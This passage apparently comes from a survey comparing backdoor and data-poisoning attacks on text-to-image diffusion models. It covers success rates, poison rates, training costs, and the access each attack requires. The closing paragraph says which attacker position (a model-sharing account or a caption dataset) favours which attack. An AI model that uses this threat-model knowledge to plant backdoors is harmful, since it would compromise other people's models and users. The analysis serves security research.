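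Success rates are comparable only if the test and the target are the same. DreamBooth had a higher success rate than EvilEdit when measured with ViT (43.3% to 37.1%), but a lower one when measured with GPT-4o (51.3% to 61.1%). The tests differ much more across papers. Huang and colleagues used CLIP and counted any dog as a success, whereas attacks with a fixed target have to reproduce one particular picture. MSE can rank attacks only if they target the same fixed picture and use the same pixel scale.

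Poison rates are also of limited use for comparison. The benchmark lists 100% for VillanDiffusion's caption attack and 10% for BadDiffusion, but the 100% is less extreme than it sounds because each caption also appears without its trigger. Counts of poisoned examples are just as hard to compare. Struppek and colleagues used thousands of captions, which take almost no effort to collect, while the personalisation attack used a handful of photographs. We can't tell from either number whether an outsider could have slipped the examples into somebody else's dataset.

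The original papers report training in epochs, steps, seconds or days, on different machines. The benchmark makes training times easier to compare by using common hardware, and the gap between 17 seconds for EvilEdit and hours for BadT2I is too large to be an accident. Smaller gaps depend on the settings. TrojDiff took about 20 times as long as BadDiffusion, but Lin and colleagues trained it for ten times as many epochs. BadT2I's patch attack took nearly twice as long as its object attack with a quarter of the steps, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why.

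The attacks can be only partly ranked by the access they require. BadDiffusion requires control of training, which includes control of the data, so it demands more than Pan and colleagues' attack, which requires only the data. ReD can't be ranked against Pan and colleagues' attack because it requires a finished generator but no data, while theirs requires data but no generator. An attacker who runs a model-sharing account would find ReD easier, while one who hosts a collection of captioned pictures would find data poisoning easier.
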